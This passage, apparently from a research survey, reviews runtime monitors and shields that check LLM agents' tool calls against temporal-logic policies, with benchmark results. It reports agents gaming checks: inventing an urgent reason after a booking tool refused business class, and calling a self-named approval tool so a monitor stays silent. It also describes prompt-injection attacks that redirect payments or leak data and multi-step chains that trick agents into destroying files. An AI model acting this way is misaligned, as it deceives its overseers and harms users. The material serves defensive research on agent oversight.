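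In a shopping test, the guardrail had to bring an overfull cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training, while the best small Llama model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the models. In a third test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver. With a driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the failure rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%, even though the researchers gave the guardrail the correct manoeuvre each time and left it to choose only the wording. This matters for any system that uses a human as the baseline, because a warning does not work as a fallback if the human ignores it.

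The method also needs a simulator that reliably detects when something has gone wrong. Such simulators exist for driving, but someone would have to build one for an agent with access to a company's email, files and bank account. Any errors in it would carry over to the monitor.

### Adding up probabilities across layers

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) accept that some checks will be imperfect and examine what can still be said about the whole system. They argue that no single guardrail can be enough, because the information it needs arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms. Before it sets off, the first layer checks the plan against the user's intent and the house rules, such as no visits during rest hours. The second layer compares the plan with the actual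 situation and blocks a room that is closed for a medical procedure. The third controls the robot's movement and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor. The fallbacks include a restricted plan, a safe stop and human takeover.

Each layer has a contract, which states what the layer assumes and what it then guarantees with some probability. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. If $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$ are the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees, then

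$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = p_U \cdot p_{O|U} \cdot p_{F|OU} \ \ge\ p_U + p_O + p_F - 2,$$

where $p_{O|U}$ is the probability for the second layer given that the first has held, and $p_{F|OU}$ is the one for the third given both. With 99% for each layer, the system is safe at least 97% of the time, however the failures are related.

Bensalem and colleagues give another lower bound, which adds to the right-hand side the probabilities that two layers fail together. That bound is wrong when all three can fail at once. Suppose the layers share one language model, all three fail whenever it breaks down, which happens in 10% of cases, and nothing else ever fails. The bound gives $0.7 + 0.3 = 100\%$, but the system is safe only 90% of the time. The simpler bound above is the better choice, because a shared model is the situation they worry about elsewhere in the paper.

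Like the Simplex proof, the contracts require each stage to end in a state that satisfies the next stage's assumptions, but they do not guarantee safety for unlimited time. If 97% is the probability that a single plan is safe and plans fail independently, the chance that a hundred plans in a row are all safe is about 5%. That probability is also hard to estimate because, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, each step of an agent depends on the steps before it, so the standard statistics for independent samples do not apply. An attacker makes the estimate even less reliable by choosing the cases in which a layer fails.

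They also argue that yes-or-no certification of the whole system is ill-defined because language models are random. That does not follow for every rule, since the Simplex proof holds whether or not the advanced controller is random. Randomness becomes a problem when a language model is one of the trusted components, as it may be in a layer that judges whether a plan matches the user's intent. When the developer installs a new model, the proof still holds if the model is only the advanced controller, but the layered design requires estimating all the probabilities again from new runs.

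## Sequence rules for tool calls and the shields built on them

Shields and Simplex modules need a policy that software can evaluate, but companies usually have a manual written for employees. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a travel manual that requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km and restricts business class to urgent trips with no economy seat left. Someone has to turn such rules into formulas, and a gate has to check every tool call against them.

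Several groups have built such gates since 2025. The gates differ mainly in when they check a call and how they handle a duty the agent has not yet fulfilled, such as making a booking the user asked for.

### Rules A, B and C as formulas

Many of these systems use linear temporal logic or a close relative. A formula describes the trace from the position of one event. Its basic parts are tests on that event, such as "this call transfers amount $a$ to account $p$". Its operators apply the tests to other events:

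- $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ ("globally") means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later event.
- $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") means that $\varphi$ holds now or at some later event.
- $\mathbf{O}\,\varphi$ ("once") means that $\varphi$ holds now or held at some earlier event.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{W}\,\psi$ ("weak until") means that $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ does, or to the end if $\psi$ never does.

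Rule A, which requires the user to approve each payee and amount before the transfer, becomes

$$\forall p, a:\ \mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathit{transfer}(p,a) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\mathit{approve}(p,a)\big),$$

and rule C, which forbids sending anything after the user revokes access, becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathit{revoke} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg(\mathit{transfer} \vee \mathit{email})\big).$$

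The operator $\mathbf{O}$ suits a gate because it depends only on the history. It is convenient but adds no expressive power, since we could also write rule A as $\neg\mathit{transfer}(p,a)\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{approve}(p,a)$ for every $p$ and $a$.

Rule B, the daily cap, requires addition, which temporal operators cannot do. The gate therefore keeps the total $\mathit{spent}(p,d)$ already transferred to $p$ on day $d$, and the formula only tests it:

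$$\forall p, d, a:\ \mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathit{transfer}(p,a)\ \text{on day}\ d \rightarrow \mathit{spent}(p,d) + a \le 1000\big).$$

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns every counter comparison into a yes-or-no test that the gate can evaluate at the current event, so the temporal part of the rule stays simple.

The quantifier "for all $p$ and $a$" matters as much as the operators. If rule A required only that some approval precede every transfer, approving the plumber's account would permit a payment to the forger's account. Leaving out the data can also make a rule too strict, as in the travel example, where the rule would forbid flights on every route after finding one short distance. Anand and colleagues' system, MENTOR, tracks each route separately, so a distance check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal.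 Kekatos and colleagues use first-order temporal logic for the same purpose on recorded runs.

Because agent runs end, MENTOR and the system by Xiao and colleagues both use a finite-trace version of the logic, which treats the last event as the real end of the run. Eisner and colleagues described this as the neutral view of truncated runs. Under this view, rule E requires every receipt to exist before the run ends.

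### One trace through the checker

The checker needs only the earlier automaton's memory for rules A and C and the daily totals for rule B. Suppose the user approves two separate bills from the plumber, whose account is K, and the assistant also tries to pay the forged account N.

| Event | A: approved earlier? | B: day's total if allowed | C: revoked earlier? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: user approves 480 and 600 for K | | | | Record |
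| Monday: transfer 480 to K | Yes | 480 | No | Allow |
| Monday: transfer 480 to N | No | 480 | No | Block |
| Monday: transfer 600 to K | Yes | 1,080 | No | Block |
| Tuesday: transfer 600 to K | Yes | 600 | No | Allow |
| Tuesday: user revokes access | | | | Record |
| Tuesday: email to the plumber | | | Yes | Block |
| Tuesday: issue receipt | | | | Allow |

A blocked transfer doesn't count toward the totals, because no money moved. The 600-euro transfer breaks the cap on Monday but not on Tuesday, when the total for K resets to zero.

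### Whether a rule can ever fire

A rule that can never block anything is probably a mistake, so its author may want to check for this before installing it. Ray proves that no algorithm can do this check for every policy in a language with two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero.

The proof uses a Minsky machine, a minimal computer with two counters. Each line of its program either adds one to a counter and jumps to another line, or tests whether a counter is zero. If the counter is zero, the machine jumps to one line; otherwise it subtracts one and jumps to another. Ray turns the program into a policy in which each call to a tool named "tick" executes one line and reaching the halt line is a violation. The policy therefore blocks a call if and only if the program halts, and no algorithm can decide whether every such program halts.

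Ordinary rules could require such counters. A cap on net spending, for example, needs a total that falls when a payee refunds money. Recording payments and refunds in two totals that only grow does not avoid the problem if the policy may compare them. Their difference then acts as a counter that can fall.

Ray's decidable fragment therefore allows only counters that never decrease, and compares each one only with fixed numbers. The check can treat all totals above a cap as one value, as a gate does for rule B. It also needs to consider only one payee, because a run that breaks one payee's cap still breaks it after the calls for other payees are deleted. The remaining search is finite and lies in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, though possibly in exponential time. The fragment covers caps, revocation and rules that require authentication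 before access.

### AgentSpec: a trigger, a condition and a response

In *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. The paper's example rule is triggered by a transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is outside the user's family. The other possible responses are to stop the action, call a predefined action instead or have a language model examine the agent's plan. The last response provides no guarantee, because the model may approve a forbidden call.

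AgentSpec's language has no temporal operators, so a rule about the order of calls needs a condition whose code searches the earlier calls. The checker's correctness therefore depends partly on code that the rule's author writes.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on agents that run code, control household robots and drive simulated cars. The rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous robot actions and all traffic violations in the tested scenarios. They then had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. About 96% of the robot actions that o1's rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Its driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. Checking the rules takes milliseconds, so the hard part is writing a complete set.

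### Agent-C: checking a call as the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which checks a call before the model has finished its turn. Developers write rules with words such as `Before`, `After` and `Forall`. Rule A could read

`Before(transfer(to=p, amount=a), True, approve(to=q, amount=b), p == q && a == b)`

Agent-C translates this into first-order logic. For every transfer of amount $a$ to account $p$ at time $t$, there must be an approval of the same amount for the same account at an earlier time $t'$. A rule can also query a tool's database, for example to check that an order belongs to the authenticated customer.

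Once the model has written a tool name and its arguments, Agent-C appends the call to the trace $\tau$ and gives the solver Z3 the formula

$$[\![\tau]\!] \wedge [\![\Psi]\!],$$

where $\Psi$ is the policy. Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical formulas about numbers, text and other data. The formula leaves the rest of the run open, so it is satisfiable exactly when some continuation complies. Agent-C lets the call through only if the solver finds the formula satisfiable. Otherwise, with a model whose internals are accessible, it discards the text of the call and has the model generate another. With models behind a company's interface it has to prompt again from the beginning. After a fixed number of failures, the model receives an error message.

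Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant trace stays compliant after any call that Agent-C returns. A trace is compliant here if some good continuation exists, which is a weaker condition than the one a shield enforces. In the earlier production example, the shield blocks the test when two turns are left, but this check would allow it.

Every tested model complied fully under Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with 115 retail and 50 airline cases, up from 77.4% compliance for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. The theorem predicts full compliance, so the effect on completed tasks is more informative. The share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. For the open model Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, the share rose from 25.5% to 53.3% under Agent-C and to 37.4% under AgentSpec, but fell to 9.6%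 under DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether calls comply.

### MENTOR: from a manual to a game

MENTOR adds advice to refusals. Anand and colleagues found that agents often respond to a bare refusal by repeating the call. In one run, DynaGuard blocked 50 consecutive calls by the small model Gemma 4, including harmless look-ups, because it misread a confirmation rule. In a flight task, the user asked for business class without an urgent reason. AgentSpec blocked that booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy, and in five of those runs the agent booked nothing.

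To build MENTOR's shield, language models first translate the manual into temporal formulas and conditions on arguments. Ordinary software then builds a game against the environment, as for other shields. Each state of the game stores the requirements that the rest of the run still has to meet. A strategy template marks each call as unsafe, progressing or neither. An unsafe call breaks a requirement immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, while a progressing call brings an open duty closer to completion. For a requested trip, the template looks roughly like this:

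| Situation | Unsafe | Progressing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance not yet checked | Any booking, "done" | Distance check |
| Distance under 500 km | Flight booking, "done" | Train booking |
| Distance 500 km or more | "Done" | Train or flight booking |
| Booking confirmed | | "Done" |

MENTOR executes any call that is not unsafe, even an unhelpful one such as checking the distance again, and adds a reminder of the open duties to the result. If a call is unsafe, MENTOR returns the sentence of the manual that the call would break and suggests a permitted call.

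The template covers only the choice of tool. A separate condition governs business class on a route from $x$ to $y$:

$$\mathit{class} \neq \text{business}\ \vee\ B_{x,y},$$

where $B_{x,y}$ is true only if the history establishes an urgent reason and the lack of an economy seat. Checking a proposed booking requires only evaluating this condition. MENTOR uses Z3 to find permitted arguments, so it can return the same booking with economy class. This also prevents a trick that unshielded agents often used, which was to invent an urgent reason after the booking tool rejected business class.

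With open models, MENTOR can intervene while the model is generating a call. It gives zero probability to text that can lead only to unsafe tools and raises the probability of text that leads to progressing ones. The boost grows with each step the agent delays. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because a combination of individually acceptable arguments can still be unacceptable.

The rules apply to structured events, but requests and some tool results arrive as ordinary text. MENTOR uses another language model, the labeller, to turn "I need to get from Toronto to Chicago" into a request event and to assign each free-text result one of a few labels. The shield's decisions are deterministic given the labels, but its guarantees hold only if the labels are correct. In one domain, Anand and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 as labeller with several open models. The share of tasks in which all three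 runs complied fell from about 80% to under 10%, lower than agents achieved there without a shield. A four-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4.1's labels brought the share back to 60–68%.

### What refusing "done" guarantees

MENTOR refuses the agent's final "done" call while a duty is open, which turns a duty with no deadline into a safety property. The requirement "eventually book the trip" has no bad prefix while the run continues, because the agent could still book it, but "never finish with the trip unbooked" has one that ends with the "done" call, which the gate controls. If the gate accepts "done", the recorded events therefore fulfil every duty in the specification.

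Nothing guarantees that the run will get that far, because every train may be full, or the agent may ignore the advice and keep making harmless calls. Anand and colleagues do not count a failed booking as fulfilling the duty, so the agent may give up only if the formula includes an explicit exception. In practice, they limit how long MENTOR can refuse "done". On MANTRA, their main benchmark, the agent has 40 calls, and MENTOR accepts "done" after 25 even if duties are still open. An accepted "done" therefore means that the agent either fulfilled its duties or had already made 25 calls.

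The game does not remove this uncertainty, because no strategy can guarantee a confirmed booking if the environment can reject every one. Anand and colleagues therefore define a call as safe if some compliant complete trace still exists after it. Like Agent-C's check, this definition allows calls that depend on favorable tool results, whereas the winning region of an ordinary shield excludes them.

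A run with no open duties may still fail the user, because the manual may omit something the user wanted and MENTOR does not check what the agent writes. For example, MENTOR could reject "done" until the flight exists and still let the agent report the wrong departure time.

Other systems treat the end of a run differently. Agent-C lets the model stop with a required call outstanding but marks the run as ending in error. Xiao and colleagues' system also lets the session end and records a failure. Their gate blocks a call only if it causes a violation that no later call can fix, so it allows a refund that still needs a follow-up notice, and that requirement stays pending until the session closes.

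### How much MENTOR improved compliance

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it only if all five runs succeeded. This is a demanding measure, and a sensible one for a company that processes the same kind of request every day. The results for two small commercial models on MANTRA, with standard errors of five to eight points, were:

| Domain (number of tasks) | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
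|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (47) | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (43) | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail (57) | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline (44) | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The airline result for GPT-5.4 mini is a large improvement. The three-point gain for Haiku on retail tasks is well within the error. Even in the best retail result, 60% of tasks fail at least once in five runs.

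Part of the gain is greater consistency. With the shield, the share of airline tasks that Haiku completed in all five runs rose by nine points, while its average success on a single run stayed at 67%. For GPT-5.4 mini on Sneaky Sasquatch, the share of tasks with at least one success in five runs fell from 95% to 86%. A mistranslated rule could cause this by blocking the correct solution in every run of a task, but the samples are too small to be sure.

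On AgentOrca, another benchmark, the small open model Llama 3.1 completed no banking task in all five runs without help. With MENTOR's written advice, it did so on 76% of them, and the stronger Qwen3.6 rose from 82% to 90%. But in average single-run success with Qwen3.6, AgentSpec scored slightly higher than MENTOR on operations (84% against 79%) and retail (51% against 49%), using rules that MENTOR's translation process had written.

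Anand and colleagues also found that SOP-Bench's scoring missed violations because it checks what tools return but not what agents send them. In its patient-intake tasks, agents are supposed to look up a patient's insurance status and pass it to the registration tool, but the simulated tool ignores its inputs and always returns the right answer. In 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, the agent had sent values that did not match the look-ups. None of the runs counted as successful with MENTOR's written advice had this fault.

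### Simple gates can do much of the work

Some useful gates need no temporal logic. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes four short checks for airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids, so 78% of the failures produced no error message. Each check reads the database before the agent changes it. Over 250 runs, the success rate with GPT-4o-mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and 750 further runs showed nearly the same gain.

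The check on whether a reservation may be cancelled produced almost all of the improvement. It fired 161 times and was right every time, while another check was right only 5% of the time. The gates added little in a retail domain where the tools already rejected forbidden requests. If a gate crashes, this system lets the call proceed, which avoids mistaken refusals, but the guarantee therefore holds only while the gate's code works.

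In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) judged that software could enforce 74% of the requirements in three benchmarks without a language model. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on the arguments of a call. That high share may partly reflect how the applications store data. If a database records that a customer has already received a refund, checking that field replaces a rule about the sequence of past calls. Rules about approval or disclosure need a trace when no tool records the relevant fact.

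### Enforcement and repeated attempts

A gate prevents the effects of a forbidden call, but the model may keep proposing such calls. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with manipulative requests for protected data in fields such as finance and law. It compared runs with no monitor, with a monitor that only recorded calls, and with one that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from results. The experiment consisted of 17,420 runs, including those with harmless control requests.

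With neutral instructions, enforcement reduced the share of runs in which the model made a forbidden call and then disclosed personal data, by amounts ranging from 6 percentage points for Claude to 31 for GLM-4.7. Enforcement did not detectably change how often any model attempted a forbidden call. The largest difference in attempts was 4.5 points, and with about 252 runs per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points.

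However, this measure could hardly have detected deterrence. The model received no sign of the enforcement until the gate refused a call, and by then the run already counted as containing an attempt. The result shows that an undisclosed gate does not make the first attempt rarer, but the measure does not cover how a refusal affects later attempts.

In Ray's 389 paired runs with and without a gate based on a small language model, injected attacks succeeded only without the gate in 34 pairs and only with it in 5. From those 5 pairs, Ray concludes that blocking a call changes what the agent does next, sometimes for the worse. A developer therefore can't predict a gate's effect just by counting how many calls it would have blocked in old recordings.

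### From written policy to formal rules

A gate enforces the formula, including any mistake in it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often a language model makes such mistakes when it extracts rules from a policy. One policy sentence required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two look-up tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Another rule required the user's confirmation before the agent could check a flight's status.

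NOMOS uses a language model only to extract candidate rules. Ordinary software then tests whether a rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it, reads arguments that the tool does not have, or contains conditions that cannot all be true. These tests repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail candidates. After all the compiler's stages, 10 of 79 airline candidates and 5 of 53 retail candidates remained.

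Some rules pass these tests and still block legitimate work. Yu and colleagues look for them by replaying recorded runs of the unprotected agent. During development, one rule would have blocked 95.9% of a tool's calls in runs that completed their task correctly. Replaying can find such a rule before anyone installs it, but only if the recordings include situations where the rule blocks legitimate calls.

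The finished gate cut the violation rate among calls that changed data from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. The airline agent also made far fewer such calls, 116 instead of 353. The airline's policy requires confirmation before changes, and if one confirmation may cover a batch of them, the unprotected agent's violation rate is 36.8% rather than 66.3%. A translator has to choose one reading and cannot tell from the logic which one the airline meant.

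NOMOS derives its rules once from the policy document, whereas Progent, an earlier system, has a language model write restrictions for each user request. On banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, prompt injections succeeded in 46.5% of unprotected runs, 5.6% with Progent and none with NOMOS. Most of Progent's failures came from requests such as "pay the bill", which do not name the recipient's account and so gave it nothing to restrict. NOMOS allows payments only to accounts that the user named or has paid before, so it also blocks payment of a legitimate bill from a new supplier. The email assistant would have the same problem if it adopted this rule.

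Xiao and colleagues reduce one kind of misunderstanding by writing each rule as a contract. An assumption states what the environment must provide, such as valid authorisation data, and a guarantee states what the agent must then do, such as keep refunds within the authorised limit. Software compiles both into automata, which can check live calls or recorded ones. If a check fails, the verdict distinguishes a faulty authorisation service from an agent that broke its guarantee. The method makes no predictions, unlike ProbGuard, which estimates future risk from a learned model of the agent.

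MENTOR's translation process uses three language-model agents. One writes the formulas, and another writes example traces and labels them as compliant or not. Ordinary software reports where the formulas and labels disagree, and the third agent resolves the disagreements by consulting the manual. Anand and colleagues say that agreement between the formulas and labels does not prove that the specification captures every requirement. They used Claude Opus 5 for all three agents, so a misreading shared by the first two could go undetected.

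The choice of translator made a large difference on operations tasks. With Qwen3 as the agent, all three runs succeeded on 64% of these tasks when Opus 5 wrote the rules and on 68% when GPT-5.5 did, but on only 34% when Sonnet, a smaller Claude model, wrote them. On retail tasks, Sonnet's rules did slightly better than Opus's, so a stronger translator does not guarantee better results.

People make translation errors too. The retail policy that Kamath and colleagues use lets an agent confirm a customer's identity by email or by name and postcode, but their printed example of a rule accepts only the email look-up, so it would refuse customers who give a name and postcode. The policy also allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The printed condition tests only whether the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card", so it would also accept a card that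 does not exist or belongs to someone else, unless the refund tool checks this itself. A solver would accept both rules because each is logically consistent. Finding the mistakes requires comparing the rules with the policy, or testing them on customers and cards that the rule writers did not consider.

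## What sequence monitors catch on recorded attacks

Rules about tool calls can be tested on recorded attacks without running the agent again, because a monitor can process an old trace. Kekatos and colleagues replayed published traces from three benchmarks through an unmodified version of MonPoly, a monitor for first-order temporal logic. Their general rules flagged about 70% of the attacks and 29% of the harmless runs. Almost none of those verdicts depended on earlier events in the trace.

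### Two collections of attacks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Combining tasks and goals within each setting gives 629 test cases for prompt injection. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to decide whether the attack succeeded. A language model would be a poor judge because text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

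*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that some of the benchmark's attack texts overwrite content the task needs, such as the bill to be paid, so even a perfectly careful agent would fail. This flaw distorts scores for completing tasks under attack, but not scores on the harmless runs, which contain no planted text.

In the other collection, the attacker is the user, or someone who has taken over the user's account. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents 483 chains of two to six calls in which every call except the last is harmless by itself. In one chain, the attacker asks the agent to compress a patent application to save space, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy, and finally to clear out all ZIP files, which destroys the only remaining copy.

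Language models wrote these chains. One planned the calls, ran each in the simulated environment and repaired those that failed. Another wrote innocent-looking requests leading up to the last step. Eight agents, all based on models that are now old, carried out the last step in 91.2% of cases on average. In the 390 cases that Li and colleagues tested both with and without the earlier steps, the attack succeeded 95.1% of the time with them and still succeeded 72.8% of the time without them.

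### Five general rules

Kekatos and colleagues wrote one rule for each of five types of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, and changing a device or setting. Each rule requires an earlier approval. For deletions it is

$$\forall a:\ \mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathit{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\mathit{approved}(a)\big).$$

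Unlike rule A, this rule in practice accepts any earlier approval in the same run. A script classifies each call by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tool's name.

The AgentDojo results below come from GPT-4o running without any defence.

| Recordings | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) | 29.3% (36 of 123) |
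| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| STAC | 71.8% (347 of 483) | No harmless runs |

The last column is the benign firing rate, the share of harmless runs with at least one alarm. The measured overall rate is 29.3%, but with only 123 harmless runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Even 22% is far too high for a gate. If one run in a thousand contained a successful attack, a rate of 29.3% would mean about 420 false alarms for each genuine one. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the rules to select runs for human review instead, but reviewers would also struggle with that many false alarms.

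In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, which is still early enough for a gate to block it. No rule fired in the remaining 29.9%. Some of the early alarms may have been unrelated to the attack, since the same rules often fire on the user's own tasks. On STAC, only 11.8% of chains triggered an alarm before the last call, which is expected because the earlier calls are harmless by design.

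Two other monitors, DejaVu and the formally verified VeriMon, flagged the same number of STAC chains as MonPoly. This is good evidence that MonPoly evaluates the formulas correctly, but it is no evidence that the events were typed correctly, because all three monitors used the same typed events. For example, an early version of the word list treated any tool name containing "ack", for "acknowledge", as an approval. The tool for inviting someone to Slack therefore counted as an approval, and a single invitation switched off every rule for the rest of the run. Fixing this raised detection in the Slack setting from 40.3% to 63.9%.

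### How the rules lost their history

AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the condition $\mathbf{O}\,\mathit{approved}(a)$ is always false and the rule "no deletion without approval" becomes "no deletion". A list of forbidden tool names would give the same verdicts. In the banking suite, where the agent's job is to move money, such a list flags nearly every attack but also most of the legitimate work.

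A monitor can often recognise the last call in a STAC chain as risky without following the whole sequence. One chain ends with "Delete all ZIP files", which a rule against deletions would flag whether or not one of the files is the last copy of a patent application. The same rule would also fire earlier in the chain, on the deletion of the original, which does no harm as long as the ZIP archive exists. Most of the 136 chains that the rules missed end in an action that fits none of the five types, such as editing a calendar or a spam filter.

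Six STAC chains contain something the script counts as an approval. In one of these attacks, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes the entry. The monitor raises no alarm, even though the agent made the "approving" call itself and the tool's name does not establish that any user agreed. The agent's call changes the monitor's state, which violates Schneider's assumption that a program cannot write to that state.

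### Three identical calls and two payees

Tracking history helps a monitor when the trace contains information that separates good calls from bad ones. Kekatos and colleagues illustrate this with two runs from AgentDojo's banking suite.

| Call | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Finds a supplier's invoice | Finds a planted instruction to "pay the March difference" |
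| Look up past transactions | Returns the supplier's account number | Returns the same history |
| Send money | To the supplier's account | To an account that appears only in the email |

The tools and their order are the same, and the final call alone looks equally ordinary in both. Only the origin of the account number differs. A better rule therefore allows a transfer only to a payee who has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data:

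$$\forall p:\ \mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathit{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\mathit{known}(p)\big).$$

The rule would stop payment of the forged invoice because the user's payment history includes the plumber's old account, K, but not the forger's account, N.

The payee rule fired on 24.0% of GPT-4o's benign banking runs, compared with 44.0% for the general rule about money, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. These figures are for single rules, so they are lower than those for all five rules together. The trade-off looks worthwhile, but the benign rates come from just 25 runs, in which alarms fell from 11 to 6. Across 700 benign banking runs by many models, the payee rule raised 75 fewer alarms than the general rule, which lowered the firing rate by about 11 percentage points, roughly half the reduction for GPT-4o. The payee rule only narrows the general rule, so it could not add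 alarms, and the statistical test that Kekatos and colleagues report, which compares alarms removed with alarms added, was bound to favour it.

A similar rule for email allows messages only to addresses that have appeared in directory fields such as contacts or meeting participants. In the office setting, it reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 15.2% to 10.9% and the share of attacks detected from 42.5% to 39.2%. Adding both refinements to the full set of rules has a smaller effect, because a harmless run often triggers some other rule. Across all four settings, the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, and detection hardly changed.

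Like NOMOS, the payee rule has trouble with new suppliers, which may explain some of the remaining alarms. It also checks only the payee. Yu and colleagues describe an attack on NOMOS in which the agent tried to send zero dollars with the user's private data in the subject line. The gate did not inspect the text. It blocked the transfer because the recipient was unknown, and would have allowed the same message to a payee already in the history.

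### Trusting only answers to the agent's own lookups

History that an attacker can write into can't be trusted as evidence, so Kekatos and colleagues tightened the definition of a known payee. An account number now counts as known only if it was returned by a lookup that the agent itself issued. Text that is merely formatted like a directory entry doesn't count, because the agent had no pending request for it.

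Harnesses such as Codex already make this check possible by giving a call and its result the same identifier. The policy's author still has to decide which tools count as lookups, because the agent also calls a tool to read the inbox, and strangers write much of what that tool returns.

In the replay, the new definition withstood every form of tampering tested. On recordings without tampering, it flagged the same 403 of 576 banking attacks and the same 6 of 25 harmless runs as the old definition, so the two would score equally on a benchmark without attacks on the monitor. Neither definition helps if an intruder has altered the payment records that the lookup tool returns.

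*Agent-Sentry* (2026) records origins in more detail, storing which earlier call or user message supplied each argument of every call, so the trace becomes a graph that a monitor can follow backwards. It also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row a value has passed through, because an attacker's account number may be copied from a web page into a note and from there into a payment. It treats a value as hostile if its source is unknown.

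Kekatos and colleagues propose three further conditions: a trusted contact must predate the session, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee must need explicit confirmation. The second is essentially rule A. They could not test these conditions because the recordings lack the necessary information.

### The missing fields

The recordings lack clock times as well as approvals. AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, the third benchmark in the replay, preserve only the order of events, so nobody could test rule B's daily cap on them. Rule A would flag every transfer in AgentDojo. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to show that MonPoly can handle time. Under a rule that consent expires after 24 hours, MonPoly accepts an export 12 hours after consent and flags the same export after 48. These results show that MonPoly's language can express a time limit, but they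 don't measure how many real attacks such a rule would catch.

They propose that every recorded event have twelve fields:

- the time, the session and the actor
- the tool, the type of action, the object it affects and the recipient
- the source of the data and how far that source can be trusted
- the identifier of any approval
- the relevant state before and after the action

A harness has most of this information when it makes a call, so recording it should add little overhead. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey on tracing agents' actions to their causes, would add a link in the other direction, from each result to the later decisions it influenced.

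Extra fields do not help if the user can never approve anything. An AgentDojo run contains only one user message, which states the task at the start, so the user cannot respond to a proposed payment. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to play a customer who converses with the agent, and the company's policy requires the agent to get confirmation before it changes an order or booking. Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 *τ-bench* recordings for permission given before the change.

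| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with permission before the critical call | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |
| Contains labelled attacks | Yes | Yes | No |

About 11% of the τ-bench runs changed nothing and needed no permission, so the share among the rest is nearer 59%. Approvals are evidently not hard to record when someone is there to give them. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot measure detection. Its scoring also largely ignores approvals, because it checks the final database and the facts in the agent's replies. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent that processes a return without asking can still get full marks. A benchmark that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would test rule A much better than either does.

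### Harm that the calls do not show

Some harm can't be detected from the structure of a trace. In *R-Judge*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) collected 569 records of agents at work and had people label each as safe or unsafe. The risks include leaked private information, unethical behaviour and offensive content. The published data has grown to 571 records. On these, the five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so an alarm was only weak evidence that a record was unsafe.

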